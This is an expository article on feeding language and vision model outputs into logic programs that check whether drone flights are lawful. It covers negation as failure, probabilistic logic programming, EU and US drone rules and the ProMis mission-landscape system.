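# Language and vision models as inputs to logical reasoning about legality and mission constraints

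## What neural models hand to a logical reasoner

Autonomous machines such as drones and cars have to obey the law. One way to keep them within it is to have a logical program check whether each intended action is permitted. The program applies rules, drawn from legislation and the operator's own limits for the mission, to facts about the machine's surroundings. Engineers call this program the symbolic layer. It cannot read a regulation or interpret a photograph, so people have usually written the rules by hand and taken the facts from maps and databases. Foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and used for many tasks, can now do some of this work. A language model can write rules from legal text or an operator's instructions, and a vision model can supply facts from images. Combining neural networks with explicit reasoning is called neuro-symbolic AI, a field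 that Belle and Marcus (2026) call a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

A logical program takes statements as input, but neither language models nor vision models produce statements in the sense the program needs. For example, a delivery drone's direct route crosses a city park, and a local rule (invented here, and simpler than any real one) lets drones cross the park as long as nobody is underneath.

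### One park in five lines

Suppose the drone's software divides the airspace into positions, of which two matter, c1 and c2. In the notation of Prolog, a long-established logic programming language, the whole situation fits in five lines:

```
over(c1, park).
over(c2, park).
person_below(c2).
may_enter(X) :- over(X, park), \+ person_below(X).
?- may_enter(c1).
```

The first three lines are facts. Each is an unconditional statement that a predicate holds. A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of things. Here, `over` relates a position to what lies beneath it, and `person_below` is a property of a position. The fourth line is a rule that the drone may enter X if X is over the park and no person is below X. The symbol `:-` is read as "if", the comma as "and", and `\+` as "not". The capital X is a variable that can stand for anything, while lower-case names such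 as `c1` and `park` are constants that each stand for one thing. The last line is a query to check whether `may_enter(c1)` follows from the other lines.

To answer, the reasoner grounds the rule by replacing its variable with constants, which gives one copy of the rule about c1 and another about c2. (A third copy, about the park itself, has no effect, because no fact places the park over the park.) The copies contain no variables, so every statement in them is either true or false. Fenske, Romero Schellhorn and colleagues, in *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape*, point out that grounding over a fixed, finite set of things reduces the problem to propositional logic, for which good solvers exist. But the grounded problem can be large. In *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2025) computed relations such as `over` for one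 square kilometre of Darmstadt on a grid of 1000 by 1000 positions, and each position needs its own facts.

The query succeeds for c1 because the first fact satisfies the first condition and nothing in the program yields `person_below(c1)`. It fails for c2 because of the third line.

### What comes out of the models

A language model produces text, one word or piece of a word after another. Program code is text as well, so a model that receives the park regulation and a sample program can return something that looks just like line four. It is still only a string. A parser has to accept it and somebody has to load it, and neither step compares it with the regulation. Kohaut and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek an example program together with an operator's request in plain English, and had it write the rules for the flight. They note that the compiler catches any syntax error before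 it can affect the result. Errors of meaning are another matter. The line

```
may_enter(X) :- over(X, park).
```

compiles without complaint, and it has lost the people in the park.

Vision models of the transformer type, which typically cut an image into patches and compute how the patches bear on one another, end in numbers. Depending on the model's last layer, the numbers belong to single pixels, to regions such as the box around a suspected person, or to labels for the image as a whole. Usually a function called softmax turns the raw scores s into values between 0 and 1:

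softmax(s)ᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Softmax converts raw scores of 2 for "person" and 0 for "background" into 0.88 and 0.12. These values always add up to one, so a model with only these two labels has to divide that total between them even when the picture shows a scarecrow.

A value of 0.88 at some pixel is not a premise either, since the program contains no pixels. Software has to work out from the drone's location and camera angle which position the pixel belongs to, and a small error in the angle puts a correctly detected person under c1 instead of c2. An engineer has to decide that the label "person" corresponds to the predicate `person_below`. And something has to happen to the number. The software can compare it with a threshold and write a plain fact or nothing, or it can keep the number and write a probabilistic fact:

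```
0.88::person_below(c2).
```

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) defines this step exactly. The program contains a placeholder that names a network and its inputs, and the reasoner runs the network and uses its output as the probability. An output of 0.88 can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that claims with that score are right 88 times in 100, and the notation does not guarantee this.

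### When nobody reports the person

The sign `\+` stands for negation as failure, which differs slightly from ordinary "not". Manhaeve and colleagues define the negation of a statement as true exactly if the program cannot derive the statement. If we delete line three from the park program, the query about c2 now succeeds.

The line could be missing because the camera covered c2 and nobody was there, because someone was sitting under a tree, or because the camera was pointing the other way. The program and its answer are the same in all three cases. Checking the reasoning would not reveal a mistake, because every step follows from the rules and the facts as given.

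This kind of negation relies on the closed-world assumption, which is that whatever is not known to be true is false. Logic programmers adopted it because it suits subjects where the available list is complete. For example, a train that is not in the timetable does not run. But a detector's output is not a complete list of the people in a park. A program that treats it as one will assume that anyone the detector missed is absent, and so permit actions that their presence would rule out.

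Whether a missing fact makes the program stricter or more lenient depends on whether the rule negates the predicate. `over` is a positive condition, so if the map software fails to report `over(c1, park)`, the program becomes stricter and the drone stays out of a place it could have entered. `person_below` is negated, so a missing fact makes the program more lenient and a false alarm makes it stricter. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how safe a detector is as a source of facts. The number of people it misses matters far more than the number of bushes it mistakes for people, at least for rules of this form.

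Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2026), in *Answer Set Programming*, an updated version of a 2009 introduction, illustrate this problem with an example from John McCarthy. An agent at a railway crossing should walk if no train is coming. If the rule uses negation as failure, the agent walks whenever it cannot infer that a train is coming, including when it has failed to perceive one. For critical situations, they prefer strong negation, which requires a proof that no train is coming. Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, traces the distinction to a 1991 paper by Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz. With strong negation, a program can answer a query with yes, no or unknown. A drone that gets "unknown" for c2 can turn its camera and look again.

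In the park program the change would look like this:

```
may_enter(X) :- over(X, park), clear_below(X).
```

How much safer this is depends on where `clear_below` comes from. Detectors usually report what they find and don't confirm that a location is empty. If an engineer generates `clear_below(c2)` whenever the detector reports nobody at c2, that rule reintroduces the closed-world assumption, which Gelfond and Lifschitz express as a rule of exactly this kind. The new fact improves safety only if it requires further evidence, such as an unobstructed camera view of c2 within the last second. Even then, the system could miss the person under the tree.

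Probabilities reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the detector gives a person at c2 a score of 0.4 and the software keeps the fact, `may_enter(c2)` has a probability of 0.6, and a drone that requires 0.95 stays away. If the software first discards every detection below 0.5, as is common, the probability is 1. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) defines the same behaviour for its own language, where a negated fact lowers the value of the conclusion if it is present and leaves it unchanged if it is absent. In the paper's main example, a maze game, the network returns a number for every square of the board, so no square is missing from the facts. This is a good approach for a drone's detector too.

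Negation as failure also makes mismatched predicate names dangerous. If a language model writes `\+ pedestrian(X)` but the detector supplies `person_below`, the program never receives a fact about `pedestrian`, so the condition is always true for every `X`. Some implementations raise an error when a predicate is undefined, but the definition of negation as failure doesn't require this. Fenske and colleagues describe a program's declared symbols and their types as a contract between its neural and logical parts. Enforcing this contract would catch the mismatch, but not a rule that misuses declared predicates.

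### Writing rules, supplying facts, proposing actions

Besides the two jobs described so far, neural models can suggest what the drone should do next, while the logical reasoner decides whether the suggestion is acceptable. Each job can go wrong in a different way, and one system may well use models for all three.

A model that writes rules can produce an unfaithful one, meaning a rule that does not agree with any admissible reading of its source. Usually the model has left out a condition, which can easily happen when the source contains legal exceptions and vague terms. The error affects every position on every flight until somebody notices it, and better cameras do not prevent it. However, the rule does not change, and it is only a few lines of text that a lawyer or an engineer can read before take-off.

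Nobody can read the facts in that way, because they change with every image. A model that supplies them gets some wrong and misses others. A single error may be gone a moment later, but several can also occur together. For example, a tilted camera misplaces everyone in the picture at once.

An action proposal is different because the reasoner never uses it as a premise. If a language model proposes crossing at c2, the reasoner evaluates `may_enter(c2)` without using the model's confidence in the proposal. Belle and Marcus mention robots with a similar design, in which a logical control layer works largely independently of the neural layers. A bad proposal usually just wastes time and battery, since the drone hovers while the reasoner rejects one proposal after another. It becomes dangerous if the query does not match the manoeuvre. For example, the model might propose "the corner by the playground",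 which the software translates as c1, so the reasoner checks c1 but the drone flies through c2.

Logic can guarantee that a proposed action is lawful if the program approves it, the facts are true and the rules are faithful to the law. When a neural model writes the rules or supplies the facts, however, those rules or facts may be wrong.

### From Prolog to Scallop

*Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) traces Prolog to Marseille, where Alain Colmerauer and Robert Kowalski found in 1972 that logic written in a certain style could be run as a computer program by a theorem-proving procedure. A fact in Prolog is either present or absent, but ProbLog, which De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen presented in 2007, gives each fact a probability and uses these to compute the probability of a conclusion. Such a set of rules and facts is called a probabilistic logic program. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić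 and colleagues, 2018) allows the probabilities to come from a neural network. Scallop builds on this work and makes two changes for speed. It uses Datalog, a simpler database language related to Prolog, and it approximates probabilities where exact values aren't needed.

DeepProbLog and Scallop read a network's output and also train the network through the logic. In the standard demonstration, the system sees two images of handwritten digits and is given only their sum, not the individual digits. A rule defines the sum as the first digit plus the second. The system computes how the probability of the correct sum would change with each of the network's outputs, passes this back into the network and adjusts its weights. Over time, the network learns to recognise individual digits without labels for them. This can greatly reduce the amount of training data needed. In the maze game, Li and colleagues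 reached a success rate of 99.4% after 50 training games, compared with 84.9% after 50,000 games for a network without the logic.

But training of this kind rewards correct answers, and a network can reach them with the wrong facts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin et al., 2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut. ("Symbol grounding" is the tie between a symbol and what it stands for, and is unrelated to replacing variables.) In the paper's example, a car learns under the rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Since both lead to the same action, the network may switch on `red_light` when it sees a pedestrian, and the car still stops every time. Then someone adds an exception that lets the car go in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. In an emergency with a pedestrian ahead, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the car drives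 on. Training never ensured that `red_light` meant a red light, and the error again caused harm through a negated condition.

The alternative is to attach an already trained model to the program. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on five datasets. Systems trained through the logic were more accurate on three, by 11 to 31 percentage points, and prompted foundation models were more accurate on the other two, by 15 and 39 points. On the three datasets where the intermediate facts could be checked, they were correct in only 0%, 14% and 16% of the problems that the trained system alone had solved, so most of that advantage came from wrong facts that happened to give the right answer. The foundation models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long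 overtaken, and even among the models tested the gap narrowed as size increased. For a drone, the intermediate facts matter in themselves because the law applies to facts such as whether someone is standing below.

Kohaut and colleagues take this second route. They trained a vision model separately on satellite images and only prompted a language model. A model attached this way has had no chance to learn shortcuts through the drone's rules, but it also hasn't had a chance to learn what their predicates mean. For example, a detector that learned "person" from labelled photographs will report the drone's own operator as readily as a stranger.

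## Laws and mission limits as logical conditions

The park rule was a permission with one condition attached. Real law also contains duties and bans, most of them with exceptions. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DEONTICBENCH*, use the term deontic reasoning for reasoning about obligations, permissions and prohibitions under explicit rules. eCFR's *Part 107*, a continuously updated online text of the US rules for most civil drones under 55 pounds, has examples of each:

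- An obligation requires something. A drone flying at night must have lit anti-collision lights.
- A prohibition rules something out. Nobody may fly a drone over a human being.
- A permission allows something. A pilot with prior authorisation from air traffic control may enter the controlled airspace around an airport.
- An exception takes a case out of a rule. The ban on flying over people does not cover someone inside a parked car that gives reasonable protection.

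Logicians can define obligation, prohibition and permission with a single symbol, O. If O(p) means that p is obligatory, then p is forbidden when O(¬p) holds and permitted when it does not.

It is tempting to write an obligation as an ordinary rule, such as "if it is night, the lights are on". The program would then conclude every night that the lights are on, whatever the lamp is doing. An obligation can hold while nobody fulfils it, so programmers often define violations instead:

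```
violation(F, unlit)    :- night(F), \+ lights_on(F).
violation(F, overhead) :- over_person(F, P), \+ exempt(P).
exempt(P) :- participant(P).
exempt(P) :- in_parked_car(P).
lawful(F) :- \+ violation(F, _).
```

Here F is a flight, P is a person, and the underscore stands for any violation. Adding an exception takes one more line about `exempt`. Negation as failure does little harm in the first two rules, because a missing report about the lamp or the parked car makes the program stricter. The last line is riskier, because a missed person again makes the program more lenient, and so does a prohibition that nobody has encoded.

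Some duties apply only after something has gone wrong. For one class of light drone, EU law requires pilots to plan the flight so that they can reasonably expect not to fly over uninvolved people. If the drone unexpectedly does so, the pilot must keep the time above them as short as possible. A program that only classifies flights as lawful or unlawful can't determine what a drone should do once it is already above someone.

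Rules also depend on circumstances, often several at once. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) splits Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and sorts the resulting requirements into mandatory and prohibitive ones. A ban on overtaking, for example, may apply only while the vehicle ahead is signalling a left turn, so an encoder has to get both the ban and its condition right.

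### An EU drone rule in five lines

Drone flights in the EU fall under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes a consolidated text with guidance. The regulation divides flights into open, specific and certified categories, and only open flights need no prior authorisation or declaration. Article 4 lists the conditions for open flights, including that the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay within 120 metres of the ground and, with a few exceptions, remain in the pilot's sight. The pilot must also keep it at a safe distance from people and not fly it over "assemblies of people", which Article 2 defines as gatherings whose members are "unable to move away due to the density of the people present".

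The part about assemblies might become:

```
assembly(G)      :- gathering(G), too_dense_to_leave(G).
over_assembly(F) :- flies_over(F, G), assembly(G).
open_flight(F)   :- other_open_conditions(F), \+ over_assembly(F).
category_ok(F)   :- open_flight(F).
category_ok(F)   :- authorised(F).
```

The last line, which covers authorisations, is easy to forget. Flying over an assembly is never allowed in the open category, but Article 5 lets an operator apply to the national authority for an authorisation, with a risk assessment. A declaration under a standard scenario is another route and would need its own line. The delivery drone from the park needs an authorisation or a declaration anyway if it flies out of its pilot's sight.

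Translating one article at a time can also produce a wrong rule. Article 6 lists flights over assemblies of people among the conditions for the certified category, which has the heaviest requirements. Someone who encoded that list alone might assign every such flight to the certified category. According to EASA's guidance, Article 6 should be read with Article 40 of a different regulation, and a drone smaller than 3 metres may fly over an assembly in the specific category unless the risk assessment indicates that the flight belongs in the certified one.

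Other predicates need facts that no camera can supply. For example, much of EU drone law concerns "uninvolved persons". According to the guidance, people count as involved only if they agreed to take part before the flight and received clear safety instructions. An announcement over a loudspeaker at a festival is not enough. The program would have to use the operator's records to determine who meets these conditions, and then match those records to the people in the image.

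The text also changes. The current edition of EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), from June 2026, introduces a new version of the risk assessment method. EASA also publishes the rules as machine-readable XML, and the online edition has permanent links to individual versions of each article. An engineer who stores such a link with each encoded rule can see which rules to check after an amendment.

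### The same crowd under American law

The US ban on flying over people has a further exception for drones in four categories, described in the Federal Aviation Administration's *Operations Over People General Overview*. A Category 3 drone may not fly over an open-air assembly at all. Drones in the other categories may, but for sustained flight they must comply with Remote ID, the rules on broadcasting a drone's identity. The Federal Register's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) counts hovering, circling and flying back and forth as sustained flight, but not a brief, one-time crossing on the way to somewhere else.

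So `over_assembly` alone is not enough for an American program. Whether flight is sustained depends on the drone's path and the purpose of the trip, and a reasoner that checks one position at a time, such as c2, cannot determine it.

Part 107 also requires the pilot or an observer to be able to see the drone throughout the flight. Most commercial operators need an individual waiver to fly further, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. The FAA has proposed new rules, Part 108, to make such flights routine. The U.S. Department of Transportation says the proposal would set performance-based rules for low-altitude flights beyond visual line of sight and for the traffic management services that support them. The FAA published it on 7 August 2025 and has a statutory deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final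 version. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House office that reviews regulations still had the rule on 3 December.

The proposed Part 108 could reverse some rules that engineers have already encoded. Part 107 requires a small drone to give way to all other aircraft. Ryan writes that under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to the drone. Exceptions would include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports. A program that covers both parts would need to check which one applies to a flight before determining which aircraft must give way.

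### Who may lift a limit

Operators add limits of their own. In the system of Kohaut and colleagues, a public body supplies the legal rules and the operator supplies further rules for the mission. Both kinds can look the same in code, since "stay 50 metres from buildings" could be a statute or a company's preference. They differ in who set them and in who can set them aside, as these examples from the EU regulation, Part 107 and an imaginary operator show:

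| Limit | Set by | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|
| No open-category flight over assemblies | EU law | The national authority, by authorising a flight in another category |
| No entry to controlled airspace around airports | US law | Air traffic control, in advance |
| Any rule in Part 107 during an in-flight emergency | US law | The remote pilot, as far as the emergency requires |
| Stay 50 metres from buildings | The operator | The operator |

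Most mission constraints are stricter than the law and cause no conflict. If the law allows 120 metres and the operator allows 60, the drone stays below 60. A conflict arises when the mission requires something that the law forbids. For example, an operator filming a charity run in the open category might order the drone to hover over the finish line at c2, and spectators might then crowd together below it.

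In defeasible logic, a rule's conclusion stands unless a competing rule defeats it. The conflict could look like this, where `=>` means "normally leads to":

```
order:  ordered(c2)       =>  hover(c2)
law:    assembly_at(c2)   =>  not hover(c2)
law > order
```

Without the third line, a cautious reasoner would draw neither conclusion, and the drone would need some fallback. The third line makes the law defeat the order, so the drone must not hover there. When the crowd disperses, the legal rule no longer applies and the order takes effect again without anybody rewriting it. Lawyers use similar priorities between laws, where a specific provision usually defeats a general one and a constitution defeats a statute. The emergency power in Part 107 could be another rule that ranks above the ordinary prohibitions, although "to the extent necessary" would still need encoding.

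Kohaut and colleagues have the program collect all requirements under one predicate, `landscape(X)`. This is convenient for drawing a map, but a failed query then doesn't show whether the law or the operator ruled a position out. Their printed example also joins two sets of conditions with a semicolon, which means "or" in Prolog. If an operator's rule entered the program as an alternative like this, a position could pass by satisfying the operator and ignoring the law. A safer layout keeps the two apart:

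```
may_fly(X) :- lawful(X), within_mission(X).
```

If the software lets the operator's rules define only `within_mission` and predicates that `lawful` does not use, a badly written mission rule cannot make an unlawful position pass. This restriction matters more when a language model writes the mission rules.

Armed forces have the same problem with orders. The US defence research agency DARPA has a programme called CODORD, which aims to translate commanders' guidance from ordinary language into deontic logic. Commanders can withdraw their own guidance but cannot waive the law of armed conflict, so the translation would have to preserve each rule's source as well as its content.

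### The British Nationality Act as a program

Programmers translated statutes into logical rules by hand long before language models could attempt it. The best-known example is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), by Marek Sergot, Fariba Sadri, Robert Kowalski and three colleagues. They wrote a large part of the 1981 Act, which determines who is a British citizen, as rules in a form of Prolog. The program could apply these rules to a person's circumstances and explain its answer by listing the rules it used.

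The Act suited the method because much of it already has the form "a person is a citizen if", and because it was so new when the work began in 1983 that courts had not yet interpreted it. Its exceptions were often easy to express in logic too. For example, the Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". Negation as failure fits this well, because the presumption holds until somebody supplies evidence against it. If that evidence turns up later, the program withdraws its conclusion. Assuming that something is false until it is shown to be true is correct here because Parliament chose that rule, but it is dangerous when a person in a park may have gone unseen.

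Other parts needed interpretation. As originally passed, the Act counted a man as the father of his legitimate children only, so a predicate for "father" could not use the word's ordinary meaning. The definition came many pages after the rule that uses the word. This is the same difficulty as with Articles 6 and 40, and careful cross-referencing solves it. Cross-referencing does not help with the requirement that an applicant for naturalisation be "of good character", because the Act contains no test for it. Sergot and his colleagues suggested that a program could assume such a condition and include the assumption in its answer, so that a person qualifies *if* he or she is of good character, which somebody else then has to judge.

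### When a crowd becomes an assembly

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of language open texture. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that general words have clear cases and borderline cases, and that in borderline cases the rule itself does not settle whether the word applies. His famous example, also about a park, is a rule that bans vehicles. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car, and more facts about the toy car would not settle the question.

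"Assemblies of people" is unusually precise for a legal term but still has borderline cases. EASA explains in its guidance that it chose an objective criterion, whether people can move away, because proposals for a minimum number varied so much. Yet EASA's *What is an 'assembly of people'?* (2020) lists people in "beaches or parks on a sunny day" among its examples.

A street musician in a park on a sunny day might draw 200 listeners, most standing a metre or two apart. Anyone could leave in a few seconds, although those in the middle would have to weave between the others. By the wording of Article 2 this is probably not an assembly, since nobody is *unable* to move away. But it resembles the sunny park in the examples. Under the 2020 answer's test, which is softer than the regulation's, people's ability to escape need only be "limited", and for the listeners in the middle it arguably is.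 Guidance does not bind a court as the regulation does, but a court might well consult it.

American law is harder to encode. The law firm website Rupprecht Law quotes the FAA as saying it decides case by case how to apply its term for such gatherings, "open-air assembly". A programmer could still write `open_air_assembly(G)`, but would have no general test to put after the `:-`.

### Can one probability carry both doubts?

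The drone may therefore be unsure about two things. It may not know how densely the people are standing, which is a doubt about the facts. And it may not be clear whether people standing like that are an assembly, which is a doubt about what the law means. Kohaut and colleagues give the reasoner a single number:

```
0.25::over(x0, assembly_of_people).
```

They read it as a 0.25 probability that there is an assembly at the location. That number could come from a blurred image of what may be a packed crowd, or from a sharp image of the musician's audience and a lawyer's guess about whether an audience counts as an assembly.

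It is possible to combine the two doubts by weighting each reading of the law. Suppose a lawyer gives 0.7 to the strict reading, on which only a packed crowd is an assembly, and 0.3 to a broad reading that includes loose crowds. From the image, the probability of a packed crowd is 0.1, and the probability of a crowd of either kind is 0.9. The probability of an assembly is then

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34

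The result is fine as a summary of one decision, but it doesn't show what the drone should do next. If a better picture shows for certain that the crowd is loose, the result falls only to 0.30. No camera can reduce it further, because all the remaining doubt is about the law.

The single number also misleads when the drone makes several decisions. Say it crosses ten such loose crowds in ten parks. If the program treats the 0.30 as a separate chance each time, the probability that all ten crossings avoid an assembly is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. But the word has the same meaning in every park. The correct probability is 0.7, with a 0.3 chance that *all ten* crossings were over assemblies. A probabilistic logic program can represent this if the reading is one shared fact instead of part of each crowd's number:

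```
0.3::broad_reading.
assembly(G) :- packed(G).
assembly(G) :- loose_crowd(G), broad_reading.
```

It is less clear what the 0.3 measures. Hart thought that judges have discretion in borderline cases, so there is no right answer to be uncertain about before the ruling. On that view, 0.3 can only be a forecast of what a court would decide. His critic Ronald Dworkin held that even hard cases usually have a right answer, which would make 0.3 a degree of belief about the law itself. Either way, the figure is difficult to check, because there are very few rulings on drones flying over loose crowds, while an engineer can test a detector on thousands of labelled images.

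For this reason it seems better to keep the readings separate and let the drone fly only if the flight is lawful under every admissible reading. The drone would then avoid the musician's audience, but it would also make some detours that a court might have found unnecessary. An operator who needs the direct route can apply for an authorisation to fly over assemblies. With that authorisation, it no longer matters for this rule whether the audience counts as an assembly.

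## Computing the probability that a position is lawful

A drone that plans its own route needs to know whether it may lawfully enter each position it considers, but its information about those positions is rarely certain. The map, drawn by volunteers, may show a building several metres from where it really stands, or may be out of date. *Mission Design for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs* (Kohaut, Flade et al., 2024) describes Probabilistic Mission Design (ProMis), a system that uses such uncertain information to calculate the probability that a position is lawful. Kohaut, Flade and colleagues first presented ProMis at a conference in 2023.

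ProMis produces a mission landscape, a map that gives, for each position, the probability that a drone there would satisfy all the encoded rules. It creates many slightly altered copies of an ordinary map, measures distances in each copy and writes the results as probabilistic facts. It then combines these facts with the rules in a program, which it queries at each position. The program includes rules from the public body and the operator, as well as the manufacturer's knowledge of the drone's sensors.

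### Fifty slightly wrong maps

The maps come from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. It stores a feature, such as a road or a building, as a set of points joined by lines, with tags such as `park` or `primary` (a main road). But it doesn't record how accurate the points are. In *StaR Maps* (2024), Flade, Kohaut and colleagues point out that amateurs with cheap equipment drew some features while others come from professional data, so accuracy can vary a lot within one street.

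ProMis therefore needs an error model, meaning an assumption about how far the map is likely to be wrong. It uses this to generate N random copies of the map. In copy number n, each point v of a feature moves to

v⁽ⁿ⁾ = Φ⁽ⁿ⁾ v + t⁽ⁿ⁾

where t⁽ⁿ⁾ is a random shift and Φ⁽ⁿ⁾ is a random matrix that can rotate, stretch or skew the feature. In the experiments N was 50, Φ left every shape as it was, and the shifts followed a normal distribution centred on zero. It isn't quite clear how large they were. The papers put the figure 10 where the notation calls for a variance, which would make a typical shift about 3 metres in each direction. Some of them write "10 m", though, which fits a standard deviation of 10 metres.

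The program then evaluates two spatial relations for each position. For `over`, it counts copies. If a position lies inside the park in 45 of the 50 copies, the probability of `over(x0, park)` is 0.9. For `distance`, it measures how far the nearest feature of a given type is in each copy, which gives 50 distances d₁ to d₅₀, and calculates their mean and variance:

μ = (1/N) Σ dₙ

σ² = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (dₙ − μ)²

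It treats all buildings as one group and measures only the distance to the nearest one, because separate distances to every building in a city would make the program far too large.

Fifty copies are enough to estimate a mean but too few to capture rare events reliably. Suppose a position lies over a building in 1% of the maps that the error model could generate. The chance that none of the 50 copies places it over a building is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6, and in that case ProMis gives `over(x0, building)` a probability of zero. A program with a rule that contains `\+ over(X, building)` is then slightly too lenient.

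ProMis usually stores a distance as a normal distribution with the calculated mean and variance. This fits poorly near a feature, because a distance can't be negative but a normal distribution includes negative values. Flade and colleagues acknowledge that normal distributions don't suit all such data and leave better choices to later work.

Random shifts also can't add a building that the volunteers never drew, so missing buildings have to come from other sources. In their 2025 paper, Kohaut and colleagues used ChangeFormer, a vision model that compares satellite images from two dates, to estimate the probability that a position has changed. The model detected a building that was missing from OpenStreetMap.

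### From measurements to facts

For one position, x0, the generated part of the program might look like this (the numbers are invented):

```
0.15::change(x0).
0.9::over(x0, park).
distance(x0, building) ~ normal(55, 5).
distance(x0, primary)  ~ normal(12, 3).
```

The sign `~` means "follows the distribution", so the nearest building is about 55 metres away, with a standard deviation of 5 metres. Programs that mix yes-or-no facts with continuous quantities in this way are called hybrid probabilistic logic programs.

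The conditions in a logical rule must be true or false, so a normal distribution can't serve as a condition. A comparison between the uncertain quantity and a limit can, because a condition such as `distance(x0, building) > 50` is either true or false whatever the real distance is. *Declarative Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (Zuidberg Dos Martires, De Raedt and Kimmig, 2023) describes such comparisons as an interface between the random quantities and the logic.

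The probability that a comparison holds is the share of the distribution on the side of the limit that satisfies it. The limit of 50 is one standard deviation below the mean of 55, and a normally distributed quantity exceeds that point with a probability of 0.841. The condition `distance(x0, primary) < 15` also has a probability of 0.841, because 15 is one standard deviation above the mean of 12. For distributions without a convenient formula, ProMis draws random values and counts how many satisfy the comparison.

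### Seven ways to satisfy a rule

The 2025 paper illustrates the next step with a made-up flight rule:

```
landscape(X) :-
    \+ change(X), distance(X, building) > 50 ;
    over(X, park), distance(X, primary) < 15.
```

A position can satisfy this rule in two ways, one on each side of the semicolon. The buildings branch requires that nothing has changed there recently and that the nearest building is more than 50 metres away. The park branch requires a park below and a main road within 15 metres.

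After grounding, the rule for x0 depends on four statements. Each can be true or false, which makes 16 combinations, and the query succeeds in seven of them. ProMis adds up the probabilities of those seven:

P(c | x) = Σ_{u ∈ U} Π_{a ∈ A} P(a = u(a))

In this formula, x is the position and c is the complete set of encoded rules, which Kohaut and colleagues call the drone's constitution. A is the set of ground statements, here the four about x0. An assignment u makes each of these statements true or false, and u(a) is the value it gives to statement a. U contains only the assignments in which the query succeeds. P(a = u(a)) is the probability that a has that value, so for `change(x0)` it is 0.15 if u makes the statement true and 0.85 if u makes it false.

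The product gives the probability of one whole assignment, provided that the statements are independent of one another. Since only one assignment can be the actual one, the program can simply add the products. The seven for x0, calculated from unrounded values, are:

| Recent change | Over 50 m from buildings | Park below | Main road within 15 m | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | yes | 0.542 |
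| no | yes | yes | no | 0.102 |
| no | yes | no | yes | 0.060 |
| no | yes | no | no | 0.011 |
| no | no | yes | yes | 0.102 |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.096 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 0.018 |

They add up to 0.931. It would be wrong to add the probabilities of the two branches instead. The buildings branch has a probability of 0.85 × 0.841 = 0.715 and the park branch 0.9 × 0.841 = 0.757, and their sum is greater than 1 because it counts the top row twice. But there is a correct shortcut. The rule fails only if both branches fail, so the answer is

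1 − (1 − 0.715) × (1 − 0.757) = 0.931

Computer scientists call this kind of sum weighted model counting. Each further statement doubles the number of assignments. A program with 20 statements has more than a million, so it helps to find shortcuts automatically. *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* (2013) showed how to convert probabilistic logic programs into weighted model counting problems that existing tools can solve.

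Suppose a new satellite image raises the probability of a recent change from 0.15 to 0.5. The probability of the buildings branch falls to 0.421, but the overall probability only falls to 0.859, because the park branch is unaffected. Even if the change were certain, the overall probability would still be 0.757. An operator who wants to avoid all recently changed places would therefore need the condition `\+ change(X)` in both branches.

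### A park, a bay, a junction and a railway

ProMis repeats this calculation across the whole area to produce the landscape. Kohaut and colleagues tested it in four settings: a city park beside main roads, a bay on the Baltic Sea, a large road junction with pedestrian crossings, and the tracks near a railway station. In the 2023 version, each setting had its own variation of the rules. At the junction, for example, the drone could cross the road only at a pedestrian crossing with a green light. For the 2025 paper, they wrote one program and used it unchanged in all four settings.

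This program permits flight over parks and close to certain roads, crossings and railway lines. It also permits flight within sight of the operator, defined as 50 metres in fog, 100 metres in clear weather and 400 metres over the bay in clear weather. In every case the drone must have enough charge to return. The resulting landscapes look sensible. In the bay, for instance, the usable area extends over the open water, although nobody adjusted the program for that location.

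The rules are the researchers' own illustrations and not a translation of any country's law, so the four settings show that the method adapts to different maps. They can't show that it gets the law right. The battery rule is a good example of what can slip through. The program describes the change in charge per metre as

```
charge_cost ~ normal(-0.1, 0.2).
```

If the second number is a standard deviation, this value has a probability of about 0.31 of being positive, which would mean that the battery gains charge as the drone flies. At the average rate, a battery with a charge of 90 would be empty after 900 metres, yet the program gives a drone 5 kilometres away a probability of about 0.32 of being able to return. The inference is exact, but the answer is absurd because the input distribution allows positive values. A distribution that allows only negative values would fix this.

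### From positions to a route

A landscape covers single positions, while an operator needs to approve a whole flight. Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Probabilistic Clearance, Explanation and Optimization*, calculate the average probability of breaking the rules along the route:

J = (1/N) Σ (1 − P(τₙ))

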